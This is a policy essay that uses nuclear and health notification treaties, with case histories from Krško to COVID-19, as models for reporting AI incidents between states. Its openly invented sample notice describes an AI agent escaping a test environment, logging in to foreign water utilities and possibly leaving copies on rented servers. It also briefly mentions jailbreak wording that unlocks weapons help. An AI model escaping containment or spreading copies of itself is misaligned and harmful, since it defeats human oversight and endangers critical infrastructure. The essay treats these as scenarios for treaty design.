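The IAEA's main channel is a secure website, the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies (USIE). A state fills in an online form, the system alerts the agency, and users receive an alert when a report appears. The site has more than 1,400 registered users from over 150 member states and 19 international organisations, according to the IAEA's undated fact sheet *USIE*. Users need two-factor authentication to log in, and their official role determines what they can see. A copy of the site is available for exercises.

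The agency also keeps telephone, fax, email and video links to its contact points, according to the IAEA's *Notification and reporting*. An AI treaty would need such a fallback even more, because an AI agent loose in government networks might be able to read or block messages on a web portal. At least one channel should work without the internet.

WHO's equivalent is the Event Information Site, a secure website for National Focal Points. A posting includes an assessment against the IHR criteria, an update on the situation, the public health response, and WHO's own risk assessment and advice (PAHO, 2023). WHO's assessment gives recipients an independent judgement alongside the affected state's account, but producing one takes expertise that a new AI body would not have at first.

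WHO posts only some of the events it hears about. PAHO (2023) gives monthly averages of 35 new events, 10 postings on the restricted site and 5 items in the public Disease Outbreak News.

### Confidentiality and publication

Article 5 of the nuclear convention lets recipients use the follow-up information without restriction unless the sender gave it in confidence. This exception does not cover the first message, which the IAEA must pass on to all parties, so a state can keep details of an accident confidential but not the fact that it happened.

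The Convention does not specify what a recipient may do with confidential information, for example whether it may tell its farmers why their cows must stay indoors. It also has no rule on when the IAEA may publish. In practice, USIE is closed to the public, but the agency publishes some of its information on a public website called NEWS.

The health rules are more detailed and more protective of the notifying state. Under Article 11 of the IHR, WHO sends states, in confidence, the information they need to respond to a health risk. But unless the notifying state agrees, WHO may not make that state's notification generally available to other states until one of these conditions is met:

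- WHO has declared an international emergency
- WHO has confirmed that the disease or contamination has spread internationally
- control measures are unlikely to work, or the state lacks the capacity to carry them out
- the movement of people or goods calls for immediate international measures

WHO must consult the state before releasing the information, but once a condition is met, it does not need the state's permission. It may then also inform the public if other information about the event is already public and people need an authoritative account.

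Applied to AI, the health rule could delay a warning until somebody had confirmed that the incident had spread, even though the warning is meant to prevent that spread. The nuclear rule is a better model for the first notice, which should go to every contact point at once. The health rule is a better model for publishing the details, because it sets conditions that the notifying state does not control.

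### The fields of an AI notice

The OECD's reporting framework, set out in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), is the obvious starting point for an AI form. It has 29 criteria, chosen from 88 in four existing schemes, which include a database of AI incidents and a portal for product recalls. Only seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's relation to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, severity and type of harm.

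The table compares a possible first AI notice with the nuclear list and the OECD's criteria.

| First AI notice | Nearest item in the nuclear convention | Nearest OECD criterion |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Nature of the accident | Description (mandatory) |
| When it began, and when somebody noticed | Time | Date of first known occurrence (optional) |
| What kind of system | Facility or activity | Name and version, task, level of autonomy (all optional) |
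| Whether it is under control | Foreseeable development | Actions taken (optional) |
| Where it could spread | Release, weather and water | Countries where the incident occurred (optional) |
| What others should check | Monitoring results, protective measures | None |
| Whom to call | Contact point (Article 7) | Submitter information (mandatory) |

The OECD framework has no field for advice on what to check, which is the most useful part of a warning. It also makes the date optional and supporting material mandatory. An official writing an urgent warning from a company's incomplete account would need the date to be mandatory and the supporting material optional. The framework's choices make sense for a non-urgent form that anyone may fill in.

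The OECD's vocabulary would still be useful. Its severity scale includes hazards, so a state could use it before anyone was harmed. Many fields on the form also have preset answers, such as four levels of autonomy and a list of critical infrastructure, which are quick to fill in and easy to translate. The IAEA has gone further with a common data standard that lets national systems exchange event details directly. Perset and colleagues expect other reporting systems to make more criteria mandatory where they need to, so a treaty could keep the OECD's terms and change which fields a state must fill in.

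### An invented first notice

The company, the countries and the incident in this example are all invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Message | No. 1, from the contact point of Country A, 14 March 2027, 09:40 UTC |
| What happened | An AI agent left a company's test environment and probably logged in to control servers at two water utilities abroad |
| When | First known login on 11 March, 22:15 UTC; the company noticed on 13 March, 16:00 UTC |
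| Kind of system | Unreleased general-purpose model, acting without human approval of each step |
| Under control? | Partly. The company stopped all known copies on 13 March, 19:30 UTC, but cannot rule out others on rented servers |
| Where it could spread | Utilities in Countries B and C; possibly any utility with the same remote-maintenance software |
| What to check | Logins since 11 March from the attached network addresses; new administrator accounts. Change remote-maintenance passwords |
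| Not yet known | How the agent obtained passwords; whether it changed any settings |
| Who may see this | Governments, computer emergency teams and water utilities. No publication before 21 March |
| Next message | By 17 March, 09:40 UTC. The duty officer answers questions at any hour |

The notice does not assign blame or explain how the agent got out. Without the entry on what is not yet known, a utility might assume that its settings were safe.

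The second message might raise the number of utilities to five and withdraw one of the network addresses because it turned out to belong to an innocent company. It could add that the agent had found the passwords in a public code library, and tell utilities how to look for changed settings. Later messages would report on the search for remaining copies and, eventually, give the all-clear. A fuller account of the cause could follow weeks later, mainly to help other developers check their own test environments.

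### When the details are dangerous

Unlike a warning about a radioactive cloud, a warning about an AI incident can help someone cause another one. A criminal who read the sample notice's advice to change remote-maintenance passwords would learn where to try next. The danger is greater if the agent used a software flaw that the maker has not yet fixed, because every system with that flaw stays open to attack until then.

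Some AI weaknesses will never be fixed. If somebody finds wording that gets an open model to help with a biological weapon, the developer cannot recall the copies that people have already downloaded, and the same wording may work on other companies' models. The OECD framework has an optional field for "steps to reproduce the incident". These steps would be useful and mostly harmless for a biased hiring tool, but in the weapon case they would show readers how to get the same help, so they do not belong in any message that goes to every state.

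A warning can also reveal what a state's companies can build. The Frontier Model Forum arranges the exchange of information about weaknesses in models, threats to them, and dangerous capabilities such as advanced hacking. A warning between states could contain all three, and rival governments would read it. If the notice stated that an unreleased American agent had found an unknown flaw within an hour, Beijing would learn something about the best American models that it might otherwise have needed spies to discover. Technical details of the test could also give away trade secrets. A government that had to disclose all this might prefer not to send a warning.

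Companies will often want to stay anonymous too. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes the reporter's anonymity among seven basic choices in designing such a system. For warnings between states, the product's name should depend on whether people abroad use it, since they cannot switch off a system they cannot identify. The sample notice can leave the name out because nobody outside the company has the model. (This gives limited anonymity in a country with only a handful of leading developers.)

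### Restricting access, withholding methods and delaying publication

Computer security teams have long faced the same problem with software flaws. An AI treaty could adopt their main precautions, but each one would make the warning less useful to someone who needs it.

A warning system can use tiers of access to give some readers more detail than others. Security teams mark messages with the Traffic Light Protocol, whose four labels range from named recipients only to unrestricted publication. In a warning system for AI incidents, every contact point could receive the basic notice, the states at risk could also receive the technical traces, and only the maker of a faulty program would receive details of the flaw.

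However, a restricted site with 1,400 users in over 150 countries will not keep a secret from a capable intelligence service. Smaller groups can leak as well. In 2025 Microsoft stopped giving some Chinese companies sample attack code through its early-warning programme for security firms, amid suspicions that a leak had helped hackers attack its SharePoint software. Applying tiers also takes time, and an official may leave out the country where the agent turns up next. The basic notice should therefore give every state enough information to protect itself, and dangerous flaws should be reported directly to whoever can fix them.

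Another precaution is to send indicators, which are traces of an intrusion such as network addresses, file names or unfamiliar accounts, without describing the method. The owner of a system can search for them without knowing how the intruder got in, and they reveal little about a rival's model. But an intruder can change its address, and an agent may leave different traces each time it runs, so a search that finds nothing would be weak evidence that a system is clean. Without the method, other developers also could not tell whether their own agents were able to escape in the same way, so they would eventually need at least a general description of it.

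Delaying publication gives people time to repair the weakness. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for software flaws, normally gives the software's maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. During the delay, small organisations outside the official channels remain exposed without knowing it, while attackers may already have found the flaw. A government could also use the delay to hide an embarrassing incident.

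An AI treaty could limit that abuse by requiring each restricted notice to carry a publication date, as the sample does. The notice would be published sooner if a fix became available or attackers were already using the weakness, and only the receiving body could postpone the date. Instructions for defeating a model's safeguards against weapons work should stay secret even after that date if no fix exists. The public notice could still warn that the safeguards had failed and name the affected models.

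## How states have kept the nuclear duty since 1986

In the forty years of the Early Notification Convention, at least one large release of radioactivity has crossed Europe without any state admitting to it. Most messages sent under the treaty concern much more routine events. The best-known cases involve the conduct of Slovenia, Japan, Russia, Ukraine and Iran. All five are on the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's list of parties, so none of them could say that the treaty did not bind it.

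### Formal and voluntary notices

Nobody appears to publish a count of formal notifications under the Convention. The nearest figure is in the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety Review 2025*. In 2024 the agency learned of 178 events that involved, or might have involved, nuclear or radiological facilities or activities, about as many as in other recent years. National authorities reported some of them, and the agency learned of others from earthquake alerts or the media. The review does not break down the total by source or separate notices that the Convention required from those that states chose to send.

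Most were probably voluntary, since 178 accidents threatening other countries in one year would have attracted wide attention. The entries on the IAEA's public website mostly describe minor events. On 10 November 2026, Mexico reported the theft of medical isotopes during transport three days earlier, and the United States reported that a trainee radiographer had received an excessive radiation dose in July. Neither event threatened a neighbouring country. In an article reposted by Energy Jobline (2026), the IAEA describes prompt notice as good practice even when an event has no effect on public safety.

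This habit is useful because officials who have reported a stolen isotope already know the form and their contacts when a reactor fails. But in the IAEA's 2024 communication tests, only 42% of emergency contact points confirmed a test message, down from 51% the year before. Some of the rest may have read the message without replying, but a state sending a real warning could not tell whether they had.

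### Krško, 2008

At 15:07 on 4 June 2008 the crew at Krško, Slovenia's nuclear power plant, noticed that the reactor was losing cooling water. They declared an "unusual event" at 15:56, began reducing power at 16:50 and disconnected the plant from the grid at 19:31, according to *Information on unusual event* (2008) by NEK, the plant's operator. The leak stayed at about three cubic metres an hour. The European Commission received Slovenia's alert at 17:38, two and a half hours after the crew noticed the leak (European Commission, 2008).

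The alert was reasonably fast, but Slovenia's nuclear safety agency sent its first message on a form marked "exercise". Bellona (2008), a Norwegian environmental organisation, reports that this left Austria, Croatia and Hungary uninformed for some hours. The Commission received the alert on the correct form and passed it to every EU member. Austria's environment minister demanded an immediate explanation.

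Reports differ on who made the mistake. Nuclear Engineering International's *Krsko coolant concern* reports that the Commission told some governments the alert was a drill. Slovenia's environment minister, Janez Podobnik, blamed his own country's agency, which fits Bellona's account better. World Nuclear News' *'Mistakes' in incident reporting trigger media frenzy* describes a different error, in which Slovenia's choice of form for the EU system made a minor leak look like a radiological emergency. Both errors may have occurred. The EU system's spokesman told Deutsche Welle that it often carried messages, but that officials seldom thought one serious enough to forward to all members.

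The IAEA said it had notified Slovenia's neighbours immediately. That is hard to reconcile with hours of uncertainty, unless its message also arrived late or nobody acted on it.

The Convention probably did not require any of these messages, since the leak released nothing that could matter in Austria and Slovenia soon announced that it had the situation under control. Slovenia still received a diplomatic complaint because of one word on a form. Contact points for AI incidents will also need drills, so their exercise messages should look nothing like real ones, and a recipient in doubt should telephone the sender.

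### Fukushima, 2011

The earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 cut off the power that cooled the reactors at Fukushima Daiichi. The IAEA learned of the earthquake through a seismic alert and contacted the Japanese authorities, who reported the same day that they had declared a heightened state of alert at the plant. Japan could hardly have concealed the accident, because television viewers around the world watched the first reactor building explode on 12 March.

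Problems arose with the follow-up information, which the Convention requires "promptly". Within days Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's Director General and a former Japanese diplomat, publicly asked Japan for faster and more detailed reports and flew to Tokyo to get them. Japan first rated the accident at level 4 on the international scale, then raised the rating to level 5 on 18 March and to level 7, the highest, on 12 April. The plant's operator, Tepco, acknowledged only in May that the fuel in three reactors had melted. In 2016 it admitted that its president during the accident had told staff not to use the word "meltdown".

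Some of this delay came from a real lack of information, because the instruments had lost power and nobody could look inside the reactors. But the government also had computer forecasts of where the radioactive material would travel. It gave them to the armed forces of the United States, an ally with troops in the country, on 14 March, but did not release them to its own public until 23 March.

Neighbouring states complained most about the release of water into the sea. On 4 April Tepco began pumping more than 10,000 tonnes of slightly contaminated water into the Pacific to make room in its tanks for far more radioactive water. South Korea protested that Japan had not consulted or properly warned it beforehand. It is arguable whether Japan owed South Korea a notice under the Convention. The discharge was part of an accident that Japan had already reported, and Tepco estimated that a person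 who ate local seafood every day for a year would receive a dose below the usual limit for the public. On that estimate, the discharge would hardly have affected safety in South Korea. Even so, Japan could easily have warned South Korea a day earlier and avoided the protest.

Japan handled the later discharges differently, giving more than two years' notice. It announced in 2021 that it would release treated water from the site, let the IAEA review the plan, and began the release in August 2023. China still banned Japanese seafood. In its 2024 review, the IAEA still noted international attention to the discharges. Giving notice removes one grievance, but it does not satisfy a neighbour that objects to the release itself.

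### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

In late September 2017, monitoring stations in Europe began detecting ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that forms in reactor fuel. Romania had the most detailed data, because its several dozen stations take readings several times a day, while most European stations take them weekly. According to Physics Today's *Widespread radioactive plume in 2017 likely came from Russia*, the Romanian stations recorded a short plume moving west across the country between 29 September and 3 October.

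No state had announced an accident, so the IAEA's emergency centre asked the European networks for their measurements in order to recommend protective measures if needed, according to *Evaluation of Hungarian monitoring results and source localization of the 106Ru release*. It also asked 43 member states in the region whether they knew of an event that could explain the ruthenium. All of them said no or reported nothing relevant. Russia referred the agency to a statement by Rosatom, its state nuclear corporation, that no incident had occurred at any Rosatom site in September or October.

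*Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium* (Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues, 2019) compiles more than 1,300 readings that about 70 experts contributed from 176 stations in 29 countries. The concentrations ranged from less than a millionth of a becquerel per cubic metre of air to more than 0.15 becquerels (one becquerel is one radioactive decay per second). Masson and colleagues call these levels innocuous, but their spread over a continent implied a very large source, estimated at 250 terabecquerels, or 250 trillion decays per second.

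Scientists traced the ruthenium cloud to the southern Urals by working backwards from the arrival times and the winds. The cloud contained almost nothing except ruthenium, whereas a damaged reactor releases many radioactive substances together, as Chernobyl did. This suggested that the release came from a plant that reprocesses spent fuel, at a late stage when the ruthenium had already been separated from most of the other substances.

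The filters also held traces of ruthenium-103, which gave an approximate age for the fuel. Its half-life is 39.2 days, against 371.8 days for ruthenium-106, so the ratio between the two falls steadily after the fuel leaves the reactor. The time in which the ratio halves is

$$T = \frac{1}{\frac{1}{39.2} - \frac{1}{371.8}} \approx 44 \text{ days}$$

Over two years the ratio shrinks by a factor of about 100,000. The measured ratio suggested that the fuel had been out of its reactor for only about two years, and fuel is usually left longer before reprocessing. A plant might reprocess such young fuel to make an especially strong radioactive source, and the Mayak complex in the southern Urals had an order for one, a cerium-144 source for a physics experiment in Italy.

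Rosatom denied that Mayak was the source in November 2017 and again when the study appeared. In its 2019 statement, reported in World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release*, Rosatom said that a release of that size would have set off alarms and an evacuation, and that an independent laboratory had tested 250 Mayak employees without finding excess exposure. Outsiders cannot check either claim. But Masson and colleagues record that Russia's weather service acknowledged elevated ruthenium in the region, and Physics Today reports high readings near Mayak.

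A Russian research institute set up an international commission, which met on 31 January and 11 April 2018. The Watchers (2019) reports that the commission concluded at its second meeting that there were not enough data to confirm any theory of where the ruthenium came from. It did agree that the release was large, at about 100 terabecquerels.

Suspicion of a military source remained, because Mayak once made plutonium for weapons. Hopp, Zok and colleagues tested this in *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release* (2020), using an air filter that ran in Vienna from 28 September to 4 October. They measured the stable ruthenium isotopes, whose proportions depend on the type of reactor and how long the fuel was in it. The proportions matched spent fuel from a Russian-designed civilian power reactor, of a kind that Mayak routinely reprocesses, and did not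 match fuel used to make weapons plutonium. Four other filters from the same station, from before and after the cloud, contained only natural ruthenium.

The evidence that the release came from Mayak is strong but circumstantial. If it did come from there, the accident happened at a civilian fuel-cycle plant, which is on the Convention's list, and Russia's only remaining defence would have been that the release could not matter for safety abroad. The concentrations measured in Europe support that defence, but a government deciding on the first day whether to notify could not have known them, and the Convention also covers releases that *may* prove significant. Russia never used this defence because it never admitted a release.

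Monitoring achieved much of what it had in 1986, and scientists identified a probable region of origin within weeks. But they had no way to make a government confirm it, and nine years later no state has taken responsibility.

### The explosion at Nyonoksa, 2019

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a Russian weapons test site on the White Sea, near the village of Nyonoksa, killed five Rosatom employees. Rosatom said two days later that the accident had involved "isotopic power sources". Analysts at the Middlebury Institute in California concluded from satellite images and ship movements that Russia had been testing a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and a Kremlin spokesman appeared to confirm this on 21 August (Webb 2019, *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns*).

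Russia did not notify the IAEA. When the agency got in touch, Russia's emergencies ministry replied that the Convention did not apply, because the site "does not belong to the facilities for the peaceful use of nuclear energy". It added that radiation in the region was at its natural level.

The first of these arguments is weaker than it sounds, because the Convention does not limit its list to peaceful facilities. If the missile had a reactor in it, the accident was covered. If the device was only a radioisotope battery, Russia had a better case, because the list covers such batteries only in space objects, and a cruise missile is not one. Rosatom's phrase "isotopic power sources" may therefore have helped Russia's legal case, whether or not anyone intended it to. The second argument, that nothing dangerous crossed a border, would have been enough by itself if other states could have checked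 it.

They had one independent means of checking. Russia hosts seven radiation monitoring stations for the organisation that watches for nuclear weapons tests, and their data go to all the states that signed the test-ban treaty. *Russia says it doesn't have to share data on nuclear blast* (Finnegan, 2019) reports that two stations stopped transmitting on 10 August and two more on 13 August. Russian officials blamed network problems. The deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, also said that sending the data was voluntary. Webb reports that two stations were back by 20 August.

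A network fault could have occurred in several places within a week of a secret accident, but few people outside Russia believed that explanation. Relying on monitoring is a problem when some of the best-placed instruments belong to the state being monitored.

### Notification in wartime

Russian forces have held Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant since March 2022. Because Ukraine owns the plant and Russia controls it, the duty to notify could arguably fall on either or both. Each government also has a reason to blame the other for anything that goes wrong, and other states have reason to doubt what either says.

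In practice, the IAEA does most of the reporting. It kept staff at all five of Ukraine's nuclear sites throughout 2024, and they tell headquarters what they see and hear. On 16 September 2025, its team at Zaporizhzhia heard shelling close by and saw smoke rising from three places. The agency published this in its 314th update on Ukraine, which Counter-IED Report's *From Preparedness to Resilience* reposted. By 3 October, the plant had been running on emergency power for ten days, and Director General Rafael Grossi was discussing with both governments how to reconnect it to the grid.

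This information is better than a government's own notice would provide, and it reaches everyone at once. But it depends on the consent of the army that controls the site, because no article of the Convention gives the IAEA a right to be there.

Iran shows how the IAEA can lose contact with a state when it has no people on the ground. During the Israeli and American attacks of June 2025, Iranian officials still told the IAEA that radiation outside the damaged sites had not risen. After new strikes began in early 2026, Grossi told the IAEA's board on 2 March that the agency's emergency centre had been trying to reach Iran's nuclear regulator "with no response so far". He had no sign that the strikes had hit nuclear facilities, and monitors in neighbouring countries had recorded nothing unusual.

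The silence did not clearly break the treaty, since nobody knows of a release that Iran should have reported. But a government under attack may be unable to answer, or may not want to tell its attackers what they have hit. The Convention has no provision for either case. It also places no duty on the attacker, which may know before anyone else which building it has bombed. By June the danger had spread beyond Iran. A drone had struck at the United Arab Emirates' Barakah nuclear plant on 17 May, and Grossi reported to the IAEA's board that the emergency centre was staffed around the clock. The agency had done no verification work inside Iran since February.

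### Why some states reported and others did not

One common explanation is that states report when others would detect the release anyway. Another is that the treaty's vague wording lets them judge an event insignificant. Also, no institution can punish a state for not reporting. The table compares the cases.

| Case | Did the state tell others? | Could others detect it? | Did the Convention clearly require it? |
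|---|---|---|---|
| Krško, 2008 | Yes, on the wrong form | No | No |
| Fukushima accident, 2011 | Yes, with slow details | Yes | Yes |
| Fukushima water, April 2011 | Too late for South Korea | Probably | No |
| Ruthenium, 2017 | No | Yes | Arguably |
| Nyonoksa, 2019 | Only when the IAEA asked | Partly | Arguably |
| Iran, March 2026 | No answer | Yes, if radiation reached a neighbour | No known release |

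The risk of detection explains less about why states report than one might expect. Slovenia reported a leak that no foreign instrument could have found, and the same is true of states that report the stolen isotopes and overexposed workers that fill the IAEA's list. In 2017, 29 countries detected the ruthenium, yet no state admitted releasing it. Detection did mean that Russia could not plausibly deny there was a cloud, though it could still deny that Mayak was the source. And if somebody did switch off the monitoring stations after Nyonoksa, somebody in Russia thought detection mattered.

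The treaty's vague wording helps explain two of the cases. Japan could regard the water as insignificant for Korea, and Russia could say that Nyonoksa was military and the radiation normal. Russia could have used the same vagueness about the ruthenium but denied the accident instead, presumably because calling it minor would have meant admitting that it happened. A tighter trigger for notification would not have made that denial harder, but it would have let other governments say with confidence afterwards that somebody had broken the treaty.

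No state in the six cases risked punishment for staying silent. This explains why silence had so few consequences, but not why Slovenia and Japan reported and others did not. The IAEA could ask questions and publish the answers. Any government could in theory have begun a legal dispute, but the IAEA's list of declarations shows that some parties have opted out of binding settlement, including Bahrain and Belarus, which did so while it was a Soviet republic. Uzbekistan opted out when it joined in 2025.

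How much a state stood to lose by reporting seems to distinguish the cases better. The small leak at Krško caused little embarrassment until there was a mistake with the form. A report from Nyonoksa would have revealed something about a secret weapon, and a report from Mayak would have damaged a state company that sells nuclear services abroad. This is a guess from a handful of events, and two of the three refusals or silences involve Russia, so the pattern may reflect that government more than the treaty.

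### The releases nobody knows about

No one can calculate how often states have complied, because the total number of accidents that required a notice would have to include any that governments successfully hid. The 178 events of 2024 are those the IAEA heard about, and they could be nearly all of that year's events or a modest part of them.

The known failures are also a biased sample. Ruthenium-106 is easy to identify, and it drifted over Europe, which has perhaps the densest monitoring in the world and where scientists were already exchanging readings through an informal network. The same release over an ocean, or over countries with few stations, might have gone unnoticed. Only 51 states regularly shared radiation data through the IAEA's monitoring system in 2024.

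Detecting a release does not show what the government knew. Mayak's managers may have hidden an accident from the Russian government, the government may have hidden it from other countries, or the plant's instruments may have missed it. Readings from an air filter in Vienna cannot distinguish between these failures.

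## How states have kept the health duty since 2007

Outbreaks are far more common than nuclear accidents, and they can be dated because patients remember when they fell ill, laboratories date their results, and WHO publishes news of many outbreaks. Researchers can therefore measure delays across hundreds of outbreaks, which they cannot do for accidents under the nuclear treaty. The world has learned of outbreaks faster since the 1990s, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement is due to the IHR.

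### How long outbreaks stay hidden

*Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection* (Chan, Brewer and colleagues, 2010) examined 281 outbreaks that WHO had verified between 1996 and 2009. Outbreaks were discovered a median of 23 days after they began, and the public first heard of them after a median of 32 days. One of the researchers later said in MDedge's *Widespread infection outbreaks pose biggest detection challenge* that the median time to discovery had fallen from 30 days in 1996 to 14 in 2008. The researcher conceded that nobody had yet proved that faster detection improved outcomes.

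*Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016) extended the series to 347 outbreaks. It excluded single cases, foodborne outbreaks, laboratory accidents and diseases found only in animals. The median time from the start of an outbreak was 20 days to discovery, 32 to the first public report, 36 to laboratory confirmation and 49 to a notice in WHO's outbreak news. Discovery took 5 days and public reporting 19 in WHO's Western Pacific region, compared with 27 and 43 in Africa, where more than half the outbreaks occurred.

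The study also grouped outbreaks by how democratic the country was at the time. Kluberg and colleagues saw no clear trend in either delay, but the difference between the two delays grows steadily from the most democratic group to the least.

| Countries, by democracy score | Median days to discovery | Median days to public report | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest quarter | 17 | 23 | 6 |
| Second quarter | 23.5 | 32 | 8.5 |
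| Third quarter | 35 | 47 | 12 |
| Lowest quarter | 10 | 32.5 | 22.5 |

The least democratic countries discovered outbreaks soonest and then took longest to make them public, as one would expect if their governments were more inclined to keep quiet. These waits are rough estimates, because subtracting one median from another does not give the median wait. "Discovery" could also mean only a hospital visit, so some of the wait may have passed before any official knew. But *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* also found faster reporting in countries with a free press and wide internet use, which fits the same explanation.

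### Whether the regulations made the difference

Kluberg and colleagues compared outbreaks before and after 15 June 2007, when the current IHR took effect. Afterwards, an undiscovered outbreak was 1.84 times as likely to be discovered at any given moment. They call this an 84% reduction in delay, but if the chance of discovery were constant over time, the ratio would imply a reduction of about 46%. The equivalent ratio for public reporting was only 1.18, with a margin of error that includes no effect.

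When other years were tested as the dividing line, the improvement in discovery was largest for 2005, two years before the regulations applied. By then SARS had frightened governments and the internet was spreading. Some governments may also have begun preparing for the new rules when they adopted them in 2005. The data cannot separate these explanations, partly because nearly every country became bound on the same day, which left no group for comparison. An AI treaty that states ratified one by one would be easier to evaluate, if someone recorded when each incident began, when it was discovered and when the notification was sent.

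Very long delays did become rarer. Before the regulations took effect, an average of 2.5 outbreaks a year went undiscovered for more than 102 days, and afterwards there were none in the sample. The number that took more than 117 days to become public fell from an average of 2.4 a year to 0.75. However, the sample contains only outbreaks that WHO eventually published, so it leaves out any that a government successfully hid.

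None of these is the date on which a state notified WHO. *Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region* comes closer to the legal duty because it gives separate figures for detection and notification.

| Year | Median days to detection | Median days to notification |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 14 | 1 |
| 2018 | 7 | 3 |
| 2019 | 4 | 4 |

Detection became much faster while notification slowed, possibly because officials who hear of an outbreak in its first week have less evidence and need more time to decide what it is. Over the whole period, the median time to notification was three days, about the total that the IHR allows for assessment and notification, but for a quarter of the outbreaks it was nine days or longer. The late notifications were not necessarily breaches, because some of these outbreaks may not have met the IHR's trigger for notification.

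Unofficial sources often report outbreaks sooner than official ones. ProMED is an email service on which specialists share and check outbreak reports. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* compared 322 pairs of reports from 2003 to July 2009 and found that ProMED published news of bird flu and H1N1 influenza about four days before WHO on average. WHO may have known of some outbreaks before it published anything, so the gap does not show that governments failed to tell it.

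### H1N1 influenza in Mexico, 2009

The first large test of the new regulations went fairly well. On 12 April 2009 Mexico told WHO's regional office about an outbreak of respiratory illness in a small community in Veracruz. American laboratories identified a new influenza virus in two children in southern California on 15 and 17 April, and the United States notified WHO on 18 April. New subtypes of influenza are on the always-notify list, so American officials did not have to debate whether two children with mild illness threatened other countries. On 23 April laboratory tests confirmed the same virus in Mexican patients. WHO declared an international emergency two days later.

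*Did Advances in Global Surveillance and Notification Systems Make a Difference* estimates that if laboratories had tested the Californian samples more urgently, in the week of 5 April, and told Mexico sooner, the global alert might have come around 18 April, a week earlier than it did. But by then the virus had spread through Mexico and the United States, helped by Easter travel, so even the earliest possible alert would probably not have contained it. The outbreak also came at the end of the normal influenza season, when no single Mexican or American finding looked exceptional, and the two countries recognised the pandemic by combining their findings.

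AI incidents could easily have the same feature, which is a reason to let contact points exchange doubtful observations as well as formal notifications.

Mexico's openness about its influenza outbreak led other countries to restrict travel and trade. WHO had advised against restricting travel, but Argentina, Cuba and several other countries suspended flights from Mexico, and China quarantined healthy Mexican travellers. More than a dozen governments also restricted imports of pork or live pigs, although people do not catch influenza from eating pork.

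### Ebola in Guinea, 2013–14

The West African Ebola epidemic probably began with a small child who died in Meliandou, a village in southern Guinea, in December 2013. A local health worker raised the alarm in January, but the officials who investigated suspected cholera. Guinea had never had a known Ebola outbreak. The health ministry issued an alert about an unidentified disease on 13 March 2014, a French laboratory identified Ebola on 21 March, and WHO announced the outbreak on 23 March.

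The government therefore told the world within days of identifying the disease, and no legal deadline would have made it identify the disease sooner. Kluberg and colleagues note that the months without a diagnosis gave the virus time to reach the capital, Conakry, before anyone could take control measures.

The international response was slower still. WHO did not declare an emergency until 8 August, four and a half months after the announcement, when more than 900 people had died. Internal documents that the Associated Press obtained in 2015 showed that senior WHO staff had worried in June 2014 that a declaration might anger the affected countries or damage their economies. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000 people.

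This case shows the limits of a notification treaty most clearly. Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone had too few laboratories to identify the disease quickly and too few clinics to stop it. A warning was useful to them only if foreign doctors came in response. Many countries will be in a similar position with AI, because their governments could not recognise or remove a sophisticated AI agent in their networks without outside help.

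### COVID-19 in Wuhan, day by day

*How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021), by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, is a detailed official chronology of the first months of COVID-19. WHO's director-general set up the Panel at the request of member states, and two former heads of government led it, Helen Clark of New Zealand and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf of Liberia. The main dates below come from this chronology, WHO's timeline, China's own account and press reports.

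| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 December 2019 | A hospital in Wuhan reports several unusual pneumonia cases to the district's disease control office. According to later Chinese press reports, a private laboratory has by now found a new coronavirus in another hospital's patient |
| 30 December | The city's health commission sends hospitals two urgent internal notices, which leak online. Li Wenliang, an eye doctor, warns colleagues of SARS in a private chat |
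| 31 December | The commission publishes a statement about 27 cases. WHO's office in China finds it on the commission's website, and WHO's headquarters picks up a ProMED report. Taiwan asks WHO for information |
| 1 January 2020 | WHO asks China to verify the reports |
| 2 January | WHO repeats its request and offers help |
| 3 January | China gives WHO information on 44 cases. Police in Wuhan reprimand Li for spreading rumours |
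| 5 January | WHO informs all states through its secure site and publishes a notice |
| 11 January | Chinese scientists publish the virus's genetic sequence |
| 20 January | China confirms that the virus spreads between people |
| 30 January | WHO declares an international emergency |

WHO said in its first public notice that its China office "was informed" of the cases on 31 December, and many readers took this to mean that China had reported them. WHO later clarified in a timeline that the office had found the official statement about them on its own. The first official information reached WHO through a website and a leak, not through China's contact point.

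It is less certain that China missed the deadline for notifying. The IHR allow 48 hours for assessment and another 24 for notification, but they do not define when an assessment starts. If it started when the hospital reported on 27 December, the deadline was 30 December. If it started when the national authorities took up the case on 31 December, the deadline was 3 January, the day China replied to WHO. Either reading is defensible. China's handling of WHO's request of 1 January is harder to defend, because the request called for an answer within 24 hours and China took about two days, unless the two exchanged messages that neither has published.

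China's conduct afterwards is harder to defend. The IHR also require a state to keep sending timely and detailed information, including laboratory results. The Associated Press reported in June 2020 that several government laboratories had decoded the virus's genome in the first days of January, but that officials held the results back for more than a week. Once the sequence was published, laboratories abroad could use it to build a test. Until 20 January, Chinese officials also played down the possibility that the virus spread easily between people, although patients' relatives had fallen ill without visiting the market where officials believed the outbreak had begun.

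China's government disputes that it concealed anything. Its white paper of June 2020 lists the hospital's report of 27 December, the arrival of national experts in Wuhan on 31 December, and regular reports to WHO and other countries, including the United States, from 3 January. It presents these steps as an open and responsible response to a disease that nobody yet understood. The argument has some force for the last days of December, when the facts were unclear, but it does not explain the delay over the genome. In March 2020, Chinese investigators concluded that the police had been wrong to reprimand Li, who had died of COVID-19 in February.

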